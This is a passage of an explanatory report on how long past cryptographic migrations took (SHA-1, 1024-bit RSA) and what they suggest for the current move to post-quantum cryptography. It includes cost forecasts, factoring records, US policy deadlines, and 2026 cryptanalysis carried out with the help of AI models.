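None of these shares measures how many people were at risk. Netcraft pointed out in 2015 that a site that had moved to SHA-2 was still vulnerable while browsers accepted SHA-1, because an attacker could forge a SHA-1 certificate in its name. Even if a bank changed its own certificate, its customers weren't safe until their browsers started refusing SHA-1 certificates. The falling share mattered mainly because it let browser makers refuse them without breaking many sites.

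The decline may also overstate how many systems had stopped using SHA-1. Some organisations with equipment that could not be upgraded moved to private certificates, which work only on devices that the organisation has set up to trust them. Microsoft and Mozilla exempted these certificates from their blocks. Old systems that made this move no longer used public certificates, but they still used SHA-1.

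### Where to start and stop the clock

The dates above support very different durations.

| Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Attack announced, early 2005 | Planned full US withdrawal, end of 2030 | nearly 26 years |
| Attack announced, early 2005 | Chrome's cut-off, January 2017 | about 12 years |
| NIST tells agencies to move, March 2006 | Chrome's cut-off, January 2017 | nearly 11 years |
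| Microsoft announces a deadline, November 2013 | Microsoft's cut-off, May 2017 | 3½ years |
| Google announces a deadline, September 2014 | Chrome's cut-off, January 2017 | under 2½ years |

Specialists in post-quantum cryptography tend to quote the second row. Russ Housley, founder of the consultancy Vigil Security, said at an industry conference that the move from SHA-1 to SHA-2 began in 2005, was supposed to take five years and took about twelve, "and that was a fairly simple transition" (SC World, *You need to prepare for post-quantum cryptography now*). The planned five years match NIST's original deadline of 2010. Twelve years is about how long web browsers took, but it leaves out everything that was still using SHA-1 in 2017.

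They also include time in which hardly anyone was migrating. Migration time, y, runs from the decision to replace a protection, and for SHA-1 there were several decisions. NIST decided for federal agencies in 2006. The CA/Browser Forum recommended in 2011 that certificate authorities move as soon as possible. Microsoft announced an enforced deadline in 2013, the first date backed by a company that could make the old certificates stop working. Website owners took nearly 11 years to make a simple change if we count from NIST's decision, but 3½ years if we count from Microsoft's announcement. In the second case, most of the delay came from waiting for someone who could enforce a deadline.

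A measure that no one can enforce should get the longer estimate. The shorter estimate is reasonable only when an enforcer has already committed to a date, and even then web certificates were an easy case because they expire. The industry had cut their maximum life from 60 months to 39, so most owners would have had to buy a new one during Microsoft's three years of notice anyway. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed, in widely used security software, also happened to force the replacement of around half a million certificates, and many authorities were by then issuing SHA-2 ones. Part of the fast decline in SHA-1 use after 2013 would therefore have happened without a deadline.

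Not every owner responded to the warnings, either. In February 2014 Netcraft found about 256,000 SHA-1 certificates valid beyond the start of 2017. In October 2015, after a year of Chrome's warnings, the number was roughly the same. The accounting firm Deloitte had one, obtained that February, that was valid until 2020.

### Forecasts of the cost

Because the threat to SHA-1 depended on the price of computing, people could forecast when it would arrive. Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, did so in 2012, and *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* (Schneier, 2012) republished the calculation. The best attack then known needed about 2^60 SHA-1 computations. Walker assumed that each took 2^14 processor cycles, for a total of 2^74 cycles. A typical server provided 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack needed about 8,000 (2^13) server-years. At Amazon's rental price of about $350 per server-year,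 the attack would cost $2.77 million.

Walker then assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months. On that assumption, the cost of a collision would fall to $700,000 by 2015, $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. He concluded that organised criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project could by 2021.

The table compares Walker's forecast with the estimates researchers later published. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 are interpolated between his figures using his rate of decline.

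| Year | Walker's forecast | Later estimate for a simple collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 |
| 2017 | about $275,000 | $110,000 to $560,000 |
| 2020 | about $69,000 | $11,000 |

The range for 2017 reflects two ways of renting the same computing power. At Amazon's normal rates, the second phase of the attack came to about $560,000, according to Security Affairs' *SHAttered attack, Google and CWI conducted the first SHA-1 collision attack*. An attacker willing to wait for cheap spare capacity could pay much less. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* gives the researchers' estimate for the attack as $110,000.

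Walker's figures were never wrong by more than a factor of ten, which is good for a rough calculation eight years ahead. This was partly luck, because two large errors that readers of Schneier's blog noticed partly cancelled out. A SHA-1 computation takes closer to 2^8 cycles than 2^14, which would make the attack about 64 times cheaper, but the server that Amazon rented for $350 was roughly ten times weaker than the one Walker described. He also left out graphics cards, which proved to be the best hardware for the attack, and assumed that the attack method would not improve. Leurent and Peyrin's improvements alone cut the work about elevenfold. Walker had warned that both omissions made his estimate too optimistic.

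An error in the forecast cost of an attack leads to an error in z, the threat arrival time. On Walker's assumptions, the price of a collision would have fallen to $11,000 in about 2024, but it reached that level four years earlier. His forecast of when a university could afford an ordinary collision was closer. Two academics carried out the harder chosen-prefix attack about a year before that date.

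Judgements made soon after the first attack could have erred in the other direction, by expecting a collision too soon. Nobody published one for twelve years, though it might have seemed only a few years away if 2^69 computations were at the edge of feasibility in 2005. Leurent and Peyrin list that wait among the reasons for the slow migration, along with its expense and the difficulty of using simple collisions against real systems. They expected the price of their own attack to fall from $45,000 to under $10,000 by 2025, according to Sophos News (2020).

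### The long tail

The browser cut-offs ended SHA-1's use in public website certificates, where a few companies could force the change, but it lasted longer elsewhere. Leurent and Peyrin cite internet scans by Censys from the end of 2019. About 17% of servers running SSH, which administrators use to log in to distant computers, still signed part of the connection with SHA-1. About 3% of the million most popular websites did too, in a step separate from the certificate. Neither was in immediate danger, because an attacker would have to compute a collision within seconds or minutes. But permitting SHA-1 is a weakness even on a server that rarely uses it, because someone who controls the network between two computers can push them into choosing the older method. In the slides for their conference talk, Leurent and Peyrin (2020) noted that certificate authorities were still selling SHA-1 certificates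 for old equipment.

DNSSEC, the system of signatures that protects internet addresses, was even slower to move away from SHA-1. In early 2020, about 18% of top-level domains (the last part of a web address) still used it. This was partly because of official guidance. A 2013 technical standard, published eight years after the first attack, still required DNSSEC software to support a SHA-1 method, and the advice changed only in 2019. The Dutch domain .nl changed quickly after SIDN, which runs it, adjusted its payments to domain companies in spring 2021 to favour newer methods. The share of signed .nl addresses using SHA-1 fell from 17% to 0.15% in about two years, according to SIDN's *NIST fully retires the SHA-1 hash function*.

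Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to software, is harder to convert because it names every file and every saved version by its SHA-1 hash, so changing the hash function changes all the names. Git's developers had been working on a replacement for some time when Leurent and Peyrin wrote, and had added a check that detects files made with the known collision attacks. The check reduces the danger without a migration, but only when attackers use methods it can detect.

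Remaining SHA-1 use is hardest to see in payment terminals, industrial controllers and other devices with fixed software. Many run on private networks, which surveys of public websites don't cover, and some will use SHA-1 until their owners throw them away.

In December 2022 NIST announced that it would remove SHA-1 from its standards by 31 December 2030, after which US federal agencies may not buy security products that include it. This gave companies eight years to submit new products, more than twice the notice Microsoft gave the web. NIST kept the date when it updated the announcement in April 2026. Some of the remaining uses are much safer than signatures. For example, two computers that share a secret key can use SHA-1 to check that nobody has altered a message, and Leurent and Peyrin found that their attack did not threaten this use. The 26-year figure therefore includes years in which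 agencies may still use SHA-1 for purposes that do not depend on collision resistance, long after NIST banned it for signatures, which do depend on it.

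## How long did it take to stop using 1024-bit RSA keys?

Public websites stopped using 1024-bit RSA keys around the end of 2013, about eight years after NIST first set an end date for them. By December 2026, nobody had publicly factored one. Institutions abandoned these keys because of a forecast, whereas browser makers blocked SHA-1 years after cryptographers had published an attack on it. The move away from 1024-bit RSA is therefore a test of whether people can finish a migration before a threat arrives, and of how much effort the attempt takes.

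### What factoring a key involves

Factoring an RSA key means finding the two secret primes that multiply to give the large number in the public key. Anyone who has them can quickly calculate the private key. Factoring breaks only one key, and with the usual methods an attacker has to repeat the work for the next.

The number field sieve, the fastest known factoring method for ordinary computers, looks for two squares whose difference is the number to be factored or a multiple of it. For 3,233, the earlier example, this can be done by hand. The square of 57 is 3,249, which is 16, or 4², more than 3,233. So 3,233 equals 57² − 4², which splits into (57 − 4) × (57 + 4), or 53 × 61. Nobody would find such a pair by luck for a number with hundreds of digits, so the sieve collects billions of partial results, called relations, that involve only fairly small primes. It then solves a huge system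 of equations to find a combination of relations that produces two such squares.

Longer keys need much more of this work, though far less than trying every key would take. NIST's guidance for testing cryptographic products converts a key of n bits into a strength with this formula:

strength ≈ (1.923 × (n ln 2)^(1/3) × (ln(n ln 2))^(2/3) − 4.69) / ln 2

The result is 80 bits for n = 1024 and 110 bits for n = 2048, close to the official rating of 112. The formula describes how the work grows with key length, but the cost of that work in a given year also depends on computers and software.

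### Forecasts of a factoring machine

In 1999 hundreds of workstations took many months to factor a 512-bit RSA key. According to Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer's *Factoring Large Numbers with the TWIRL Device*, cryptographers then believed that 1024-bit keys would be safe for another 15 to 20 years. In June 2002 Shamir, Tromer and two colleagues estimated that the sieving step alone would take 30 million ordinary computers at least a year. The mathematician Daniel J. Bernstein objected that they had priced the attack on the wrong hardware. He argued that an attacker could do the same work much more cheaply by spending less on memory and more on large numbers of simple processing cells.

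In 2003 Shamir and Tromer produced a much lower estimate. They described TWIRL, a special-purpose machine for sieving that they expected to be 1,000 to 10,000 times more efficient than earlier designs. *The TWIRL integer factorization device*, the project's web page, put the price of factoring a 1024-bit key in one year at a few dozen million dollars. No one had built the machine, but a government could afford that sum. In about a year, the estimated cost had fallen from out of reach to within an intelligence agency's budget, though no one had factored a longer key in that time.

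Public factoring records advanced more slowly. In 2007, researchers in Lausanne, Bonn and Japan factored a 307-digit number, almost as long as a 1024-bit key, using 100 years of computer time over 11 months. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) called 1024-bit RSA the next hurdle, but the 307-digit number had a special form that made it far easier to factor than a real key. In 2009, a team factored a 768-bit RSA number, which took the equivalent of 2,000 years on a single processor core, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. By the strength formula, a 1024-bit key would have taken about 1,200 times as long. The team recommended phasing out 1024-bit keys but saw no undue risk in using them for a few more years.

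### From a planned end to an enforced one

NIST had set its date by then. The main steps were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | NIST's key-management guidance allows 80-bit strength only until the end of 2010 |
| January 2011 | NIST lets agencies sign with 1024-bit keys until the end of 2013, if they accept some risk |
| November 2011 | The CA/Browser Forum adopts a rule that no 1024-bit website certificate may be valid beyond 2013 |
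| September 2014 | Firefox starts removing 1024-bit root certificates |
| October 2016 | Verisign starts signing the DNS root zone with a 2048-bit key |

NIST set the same two deadlines for 1024-bit RSA keys as for SHA-1 signatures, because it rated the security of both at 80 bits or less. On the web, however, almost every certificate still used SHA-1 in early 2014. Certificate authorities had already been required to stop supporting 1024-bit keys by then, even though nobody had shown an attack on them. Much of this difference comes from the CA/Browser Forum's 2011 rules, which set a fixed date for ending 1024-bit keys but only recommended moving away from SHA-1. The fixed date was enforced, because browser makers can stop trusting an authority that breaks the rules.

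The forum's rule let certificate authorities keep using their old 1024-bit root certificates, which browser makers build into their browsers. A browser trusts any certificate that a root's owner signs, directly or through intermediate certificates. Anyone who factored a root's 1024-bit key could therefore issue a certificate for any website, including sites that had moved to 2048 bits. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, who scanned the web's certificates in 2012 and 2013, found a 1024-bit key somewhere in the chain of trust behind about half of the certificates that browsers accepted. Counting only websites' own keys would have made the migration look much further along.

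Mozilla closed this gap for Firefox users in stages during 2014 and 2015. After the first removals, the security company Rapid7 counted about 107,000 sites whose certificates depended on a root that Firefox no longer trusted. The migration took a little over eight years from NIST's guidance for websites' own certificates, and about ten for the roots. Websites needed only two years from the forum's rule. As with SHA-1, much of the longer period passed before anyone had an enforced deadline.

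### Where 1024-bit keys stayed in use

DNSSEC signs the answers given by the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Two keys protect the root, the top level of the system. The more important one had 2,048 bits from the start in 2010, but Verisign signed the root's everyday records with a 1024-bit key until 2016. Verisign replaced this key every three months, which partly made up for its short length, because an attacker would have had to factor each key within weeks to make use of it. Longer keys also make DNS replies larger, and some networks drop large replies, so the operators had a reason to be careful about switching.

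Email has no comparable end date for 1024-bit keys. A company's mail server signs its messages under a standard called DKIM, and receiving servers check the signatures with a public key that the company publishes in the DNS. Anyone who factored that key could send messages that pass as the company's own. Since January 2018 the standard has required RSA keys of at least 1,024 bits and recommended 2,048, so a domain owner who kept a 1024-bit key still complies. The shorter key is also easier to publish because it fits into one 255-character DNS text string, while a 2048-bit key has to be split across two. The large mail providers could refuse 1024-bit keys, much as browser makers refused old certificates, but they would risk rejecting legitimate mail from every domain owner who had not switched to a longer key.

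### The records of 2020 and 2026

The next record after 768 bits came in February 2020 with the factoring of RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) puts the work at about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. That was only a third more core-years than the 768-bit number took, thanks to better processors and software, although the strength formula predicts about six times as much work. The record stood for six and a half years.

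On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by kjfriedo, summarises Lu's technical account. Lu used the number field sieve and existing open-source software, with no new mathematics. Cognition's AI coding agents, called Devin, helped him move the heavy parts of the computation to graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organise the runs. The sieve produced 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, which led to a system of equations with about 656 million rows. The computation took around two weeks and about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000 at market prices, on spare capacity that Cognition could not otherwise use. Lu estimated that he had cut the cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best publicly known methods.

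Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations that have data-centre GPU fleets.

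| Number | Strength by the formula | First public factoring | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 bits | 70 bits | 2009 | 2,000 core-years |
| 829 bits | 72 bits | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| 862 bits | 74 bits | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| 896 bits | 75 bits | 19 September 2026 | 30 GPU-years |
| 1,024 bits | 80 bits | none by 1 December 2026 | perhaps 900 GPU-years |

A rough calculation supports Weis's view. A 1024-bit number has five more bits of strength than an 896-bit one, so factoring it takes about 30 times as much work, or 900 GPU-years. At the price Lu used, a GPU-year costs about $31,000, so factoring a 1024-bit key would cost about $28 million. A company with 10,000 idle GPUs could do it in a little over a month. It may take longer, because the system of equations grows with the key, and solving it requires the processors to exchange data constantly. That makes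 this step harder than sieving to spread across whatever machines are free.

The sum is close to what TWIRL's designers, Shamir and Tromer, forecast in 2003, though it took more than twenty years to reach that price on machines that people own. They were wrong about the hardware. *On the Cost of Factoring RSA-1024* said that factoring on personal computers had reached 530 bits and could not practically go much further, but general-purpose processors later reached 829 bits, and GPUs built for other work reached 896.

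None of this makes it feasible to break 2048-bit keys. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, calculates that breaking one would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

### A forgery that needs no factoring

The threat arrival time counts any method of attack, and for some 1024-bit systems a method other than factoring came first. In September 2026, researchers forged a 1024-bit RSA signature without learning the private key, using 1,380 core-years of computing over five months. The working attack was new, but the idea dates from 2007, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"*.

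Two months later, two AI agents at Google DeepMind repeated the forgery in less than four days, using 391 core-years of computation. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, attributes most of the gain to better code and organisation. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own errors. DeepMind and its academic partners estimated that factoring the same key would take 500,000 to a million core-years, so the forgery took less than a thousandth of the computation.

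However, the attacker must first get the device that holds the key to sign about four billion pieces of data that the attacker chooses. A device that hashes each message itself before signing prevents this, and ordinary formatting of the data blocks the attack in most other cases. The researchers reported no attacks on systems in use. But a signing device that accepts raw data from many users is already at risk, regardless of when someone first factors a 1024-bit key.

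### Applying the timing rule afterwards

Websites took about 8 years after NIST's 2005 guidance to change their own certificates (y). As with SHA-1 certificates, x is near zero. No one had publicly broken a 1024-bit key 21 years after the guidance, so z is more than 21, and the websites finished at least 13 years early. The root certificates finished about 11 years early.

These margins are based on public evidence. An intelligence agency that built something like TWIRL soon after 2003 could have read traffic and forged certificates throughout the migration. There is no public evidence that any agency built such a machine, but one that did would have had strong reasons to keep it secret.

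The margin is smaller for recorded traffic. In 2013, many websites still had the browser choose the session key and send it encrypted with the site's public RSA key. Anyone who stored such traffic and later factors that one public key can read every session recorded under it. If the first 1024-bit key is factored in 2027, z is 22, and x + y exceeds z for any secret with a shelf life of more than 14 years. A medical record sent in 2013 that should stay private for 20 years would be readable from 2027, six years too early. Modern connections avoid this problem by agreeing on a fresh key each time and using RSA only for signatures.

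At $28 million a key, few recordings would be worth the expense. DeepMind's researchers have proposed reducing the cost by sharing work between keys. The shared preparation would cost about as much as factoring one key, and each key after that would cost about a thirtieth as much. A hundred keys would then cost a little over four times as much as one. Nobody has yet implemented the method, and the saving is an estimate from a mathematical model. If it works, it would mainly help an attacker who has a large archive with many old keys to break and no deadline.

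Some systems still use 1024-bit keys after 21 years of migration, and for them the migration time (y) may soon exceed the time until the keys can be broken (z). Operators of email signing systems and old signing devices received the same warning as website operators, but no company could refuse their old keys on a fixed date.

### What it cost to move early

The web's early move to longer RSA keys, which are slower to use, meant that busy websites needed more computing power to open each secure connection. Owners of old equipment that could not handle longer keys had to replace it or leave it unprotected. Sites that still relied on 1024-bit roots in 2014 had to obtain new certificates or show their visitors a warning. In hindsight, websites could have waited until about 2024 to start and still finished before any public break of a 1024-bit key.

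But they could not have known that, because the 2002 and 2003 estimates of the hardware needed ranged from 30 million computers to a machine that one government could buy. NIST's date of 2010 was a reasonable safety margin given that uncertainty, though it would have been badly wrong as a prediction. The margin was large enough that extending the deadline by three years did no visible harm.

Waiting for clearer evidence would have been risky, because the evidence came late and all at once. In August 2026 the public factoring record was 829 bits, and by the strength formula a 1024-bit key was about 200 times harder to factor. By 19 September it was only 30 times harder than the record, and the price of factoring had also fallen sharply. An organisation that had taken six years without a new record as a sign of safety would have had to start migrating that month. It would not finish until late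 2028, even at the pace websites managed under an enforced deadline.

Moving early was sensible partly because it took little work. The longer keys used the same mathematics and mostly the same software, and they would have been useful whenever the threat came. If the replacement had been hard to adopt or untested, acting on a forecast that was 16 years too early could have done more damage than the attack it was meant to prevent.

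## What does the current move to quantum-safe cryptography show?

Mosca wrote his rule with the move to post-quantum cryptography in mind, and that move is still going on. It is harder than the change to longer RSA keys because the new codes use different mathematics and have much larger keys and signatures than elliptic-curve codes. Those are the compact public-key codes that now protect most web connections. The forecast behind the move has also changed since the work began.

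### From Shor's algorithm to a 2035 target

Peter Shor published his factoring method in 1994, but the US government did not call for replacing the cryptography it threatens until 2015. That call came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and sets the rules for protecting the government's own secrets. LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp (2025) trace what followed in *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*. NIST ran a public competition and published three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures. In May 2022, during the competition, President Biden had set the goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. The White House budget office later estimated that this would cost $7.1 billion for civilian federal systems. The estimate excludes military and intelligence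 systems, state and local government, and private companies.

With a 2035 goal, the move had 20 years from the NSA's call in 2015. Finding and standardising the new codes took nine of those years, which left 11 to install them. Brian LaMacchia had calculated in 2016 that he was already out of time. He and his co-authors called even this timetable aggressive, because earlier and simpler changes of code had taken so long.

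By the timing rule, 2035 was also late for some data. A record sent under an old code at the end of 2035, with a shelf life (x) of ten years, must stay secret until the end of 2045. The 2035 goal was safe for such records only if nobody could break the old codes before then.

### A shorter forecast

The qubits in a quantum computer make frequent errors, so an attacker needs many physical qubits to produce each reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Shor's method also works against elliptic-curve cryptography, and in March 2026 a Google team estimated that fewer than half a million qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes.

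These estimates fell without anyone building a better machine, because researchers found ways to use fewer qubits for the calculation and fewer spare qubits for correcting errors. If the largest quantum computer doubles in size every two years, a twentyfold cut in the number of qubits needed saves more than four doublings and brings the threat arrival time (z) forward by over eight years.

Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft have moved their target dates for finishing the switch to 2029, according to Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*. Microsoft has warned that a machine able to break today's public-key codes could appear within five years. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code of the Go programming language, changed his mind in 2026 and accepted 2029 as a date to plan for. Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones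 between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems.

In 2015, Mosca gave even odds that quantum computers would break public-key cryptography by 2031, which is five years from 2026. The new dates are early only compared with the official timetable, which had assumed more time than Mosca's estimate allowed.

### What the 2026 order requires

On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which brought part of the federal timetable forward. News reports disagree about its deadline. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, an article for The Record, write that agencies have until 2035 to finish. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the final date from 2035 to 2030. The text in the Federal Register (2026) supports neither account. It never mentions 2035, and it sets different dates for different tasks:

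| Who must change | What they must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, in their high-value assets and high-impact systems | Key establishment | 31 December 2030 |
| The same agencies, in the same systems | Digital signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| Contractors covered by a planned purchasing rule | Whatever NIST's cryptographic standards require, including the post-quantum ones | 31 December 2030 |

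A high-impact system is one whose failure or breach would do severe damage. The order's dates for agencies don't apply to classified and military networks, which follow the NSA's rules. The order sets no date for less important systems.

NIST's own timetable, published in October in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), keeps the 2035 date. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Five weeks after publishing this timetable, NIST said that a more aggressive one would follow (Soghoian, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026).

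When Trump signed the order, an agency that had planned to spread its work evenly from August 2024 to the end of 2035 had nine and a half years left. For its most important systems, the order shortened that to four and a half years to change key establishment and five and a half to change signatures.

Changing keys before signatures makes sense under the timing rule, because an attacker can store encrypted traffic and read it later. But if somebody built a suitable quantum computer at the end of 2031, agencies that met both deadlines would have changed their signatures with no time to spare. An attacker using it could also read any stored record that was sent between the end of 2021 and the end of 2030 and had to stay secret for ten years. NIST itself wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin", as Coker reports.

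The agencies' deadlines also depend on funding from Congress. The government has more power over what it buys. According to Otto, new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant cryptography from 1 January 2027, so a supplier that can't offer it loses the sale.

### Anthropic's published lattice results

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds, unless one knows a secret about the grid. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep the keys small but might also help an attacker.

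On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a set of results on lattices that one of its unreleased AI models had found. The most prominent is a method for solving certain structured-lattice problems on a large quantum computer. A panel of cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. If n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed, the work grows as:

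n^(O(log n))

Cryptographers call this quasi-polynomial growth, which is much slower than the exponential growth they had expected. In the simplest formula of this type, n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2^64 to 2^81 operations. In a simple exponential formula, 2^n, the same doubling would raise it from 2^256 to 2^512.

The real attack needs far more computation than the simple formula implies. The panel calculated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation, though they are also hopeless in practice. The new method also has its advantage when n grows, but the standards gain strength by adding blocks while keeping n at 256.

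Anthropic reported no faster attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice code, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The panel distinguished Anthropic's results from recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Those attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

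CIRG concluded that organisations should continue the migration, because a quantum computer could break the existing codes with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the new standards. NIST (2026) remained confident in the standards. Anthropic was more cautious and said its results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Matishak and Martin.

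### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, jointly announced a separate set of discoveries. The three said that American AI companies had told the government about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The same day, NSA (2026) advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately.

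Some news coverage connected the announcement to the lattice papers because they had come out two days earlier. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said the two were unrelated. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of some codes that protect the internet, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping their methods and the dates of the discoveries secret.

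Neither the companies nor the government named the codes, so outsiders have had to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from which codes the NSA told operators to look for and which it still allowed that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than thought. The security engineer Ryan Hurst was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he points out that the NSA already required larger curves and longer RSA keys, so its advice might have looked the same without a new attack.

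Soghoian collected other clues. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that somebody had broken P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve. Schneier added that cryptographers can call a code "broken" when an attack takes less work than its designers intended, even if the attack is still impractical. Matthew Prince said that the government's warning was serious, that Cloudflare had received a briefing, and that people should assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. None of this confirms a break, and the NSA's guidance does not say that any of the codes it lists has been broken.

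Secrecy may delay attackers, but an organisation that doesn't know which code is weak can't estimate z for its own systems or decide what to change first. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment that cannot yet use the new codes. That would give organisations extra time if the weakness affects only elliptic curves, but perhaps none if it affects RSA as well.

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own migrations several years from now, but they have moved the date to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Moving a whole company's systems years early is expensive, so the new date is better evidence of how seriously they take the findings than the wording of their public statement, which they also used to defend their cryptographic research against calls to slow it down. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them in supporting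 a faster national transition, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

Others worried more about haste. Soghoian expected a rushed migration to cost much more than a planned one and to knock important systems offline. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the change a strategic priority, not an emergency. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wanted organisations with sensitive data to move faster but recommended a measured approach for most users.

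The dates in the June order were justified by the danger of quantum computers. Less than six months later, officials were asking for a faster transition, partly because AI models had found flaws in the mathematics. Mosca's definition of z covers any method of attack, but a planner who tracked only the number of qubits would have missed attacks found by AI.

### Key exchange and signatures

How far the migration has progressed depends on which part is measured. Cloudflare handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites and publishes the proportion of connections that use post-quantum key exchange. In early 2024 this was about 2% of connections using the latest version of TLS, the protocol that secures the web. By October 2025 it was more than half of the traffic from people rather than automated programs. The two figures count different sets of traffic, but that difference cannot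 explain such a large rise. Both figures cover only the link between a visitor and Cloudflare, so the link from Cloudflare to the website's own server may still use older cryptography.

In October 2025, by contrast, no certificate authority that browsers trust was issuing post-quantum certificates. Several technical differences explain the gap.

When a browser connects to a server, it offers a list of key-exchange methods and the server picks one. Once browser makers and Cloudflare had added the new method, millions of connections could use it without any action by website owners, and older browsers could keep using the old one. Each connection that uses the new method gains protection at once, even if other people's connections still use the old one, because someone who records the connection cannot decrypt it later by breaking the old method alone.

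Replacing signatures requires more people to act. Certificate authorities must issue new certificates, websites must install them, and browsers must be able to check them. Even then, as with SHA-1, a website is not safe while its visitors' browsers still accept the old certificates. The migration time (y) for signatures therefore lasts until browsers refuse the old certificates, which browsers can't do while many sites and devices still depend on them.

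The new signatures are also large. Opening a secure web connection typically involves sending about five signatures and two public keys, which come from the site's certificate, the authorities behind it and the public logs that record it. The sizes below are for a common elliptic curve and the smallest version of ML-DSA.

| | Elliptic curve (P-256) | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
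| One public key | 64 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Five signatures and two keys | 448 bytes | 14,724 bytes |

The total grows about 33-fold. A server usually sends about 14,000 bytes before it waits for the browser to confirm receipt, so the larger certificates can add a delay to every new connection. The new key exchange adds only about 2,300 bytes. Google and Cloudflare have been testing a different kind of certificate to reduce the delay. An authority signs a large batch of certificates once, and each site sends a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch. This saves space but requires changes to the system that issues and checks certificates.

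Many engineers had been willing to put off replacing signatures, since nobody can use a future quantum computer to forge a signature in the past. Valsorda now considers replacing them urgent too, though he would still change key exchange first. If ordinary computers can attack the old curves, attackers may be able to forge signatures without a quantum computer.

### When the replacement weakens

A new code may also fail. SIKE was a well-regarded candidate for key exchange when NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its competition in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed how to recover a SIKE key in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's users had to publish extra points on a curve so that both sides could arrive at the same key, and the attack used those points to work out the secret.

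The break did little harm because NIST had not standardised SIKE. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on real browser connections in 2019, but in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve key exchange, so an attacker would have to break both. The elliptic-curve exchange kept the test traffic safe from ordinary computers when SIKE failed.

Most post-quantum web connections now use a similar hybrid of ML-KEM and a 256-bit elliptic curve. The hybrid stays secure if one of the two is flawed, but not if both are. If Valsorda is right about the smaller curves, its security already depends mainly on ML-KEM. Anthropic's results have made the mathematics behind ML-KEM somewhat less certain. CIRG recommends using hybrids whose parts depend on different mathematics and choosing the highest security level each application can support.

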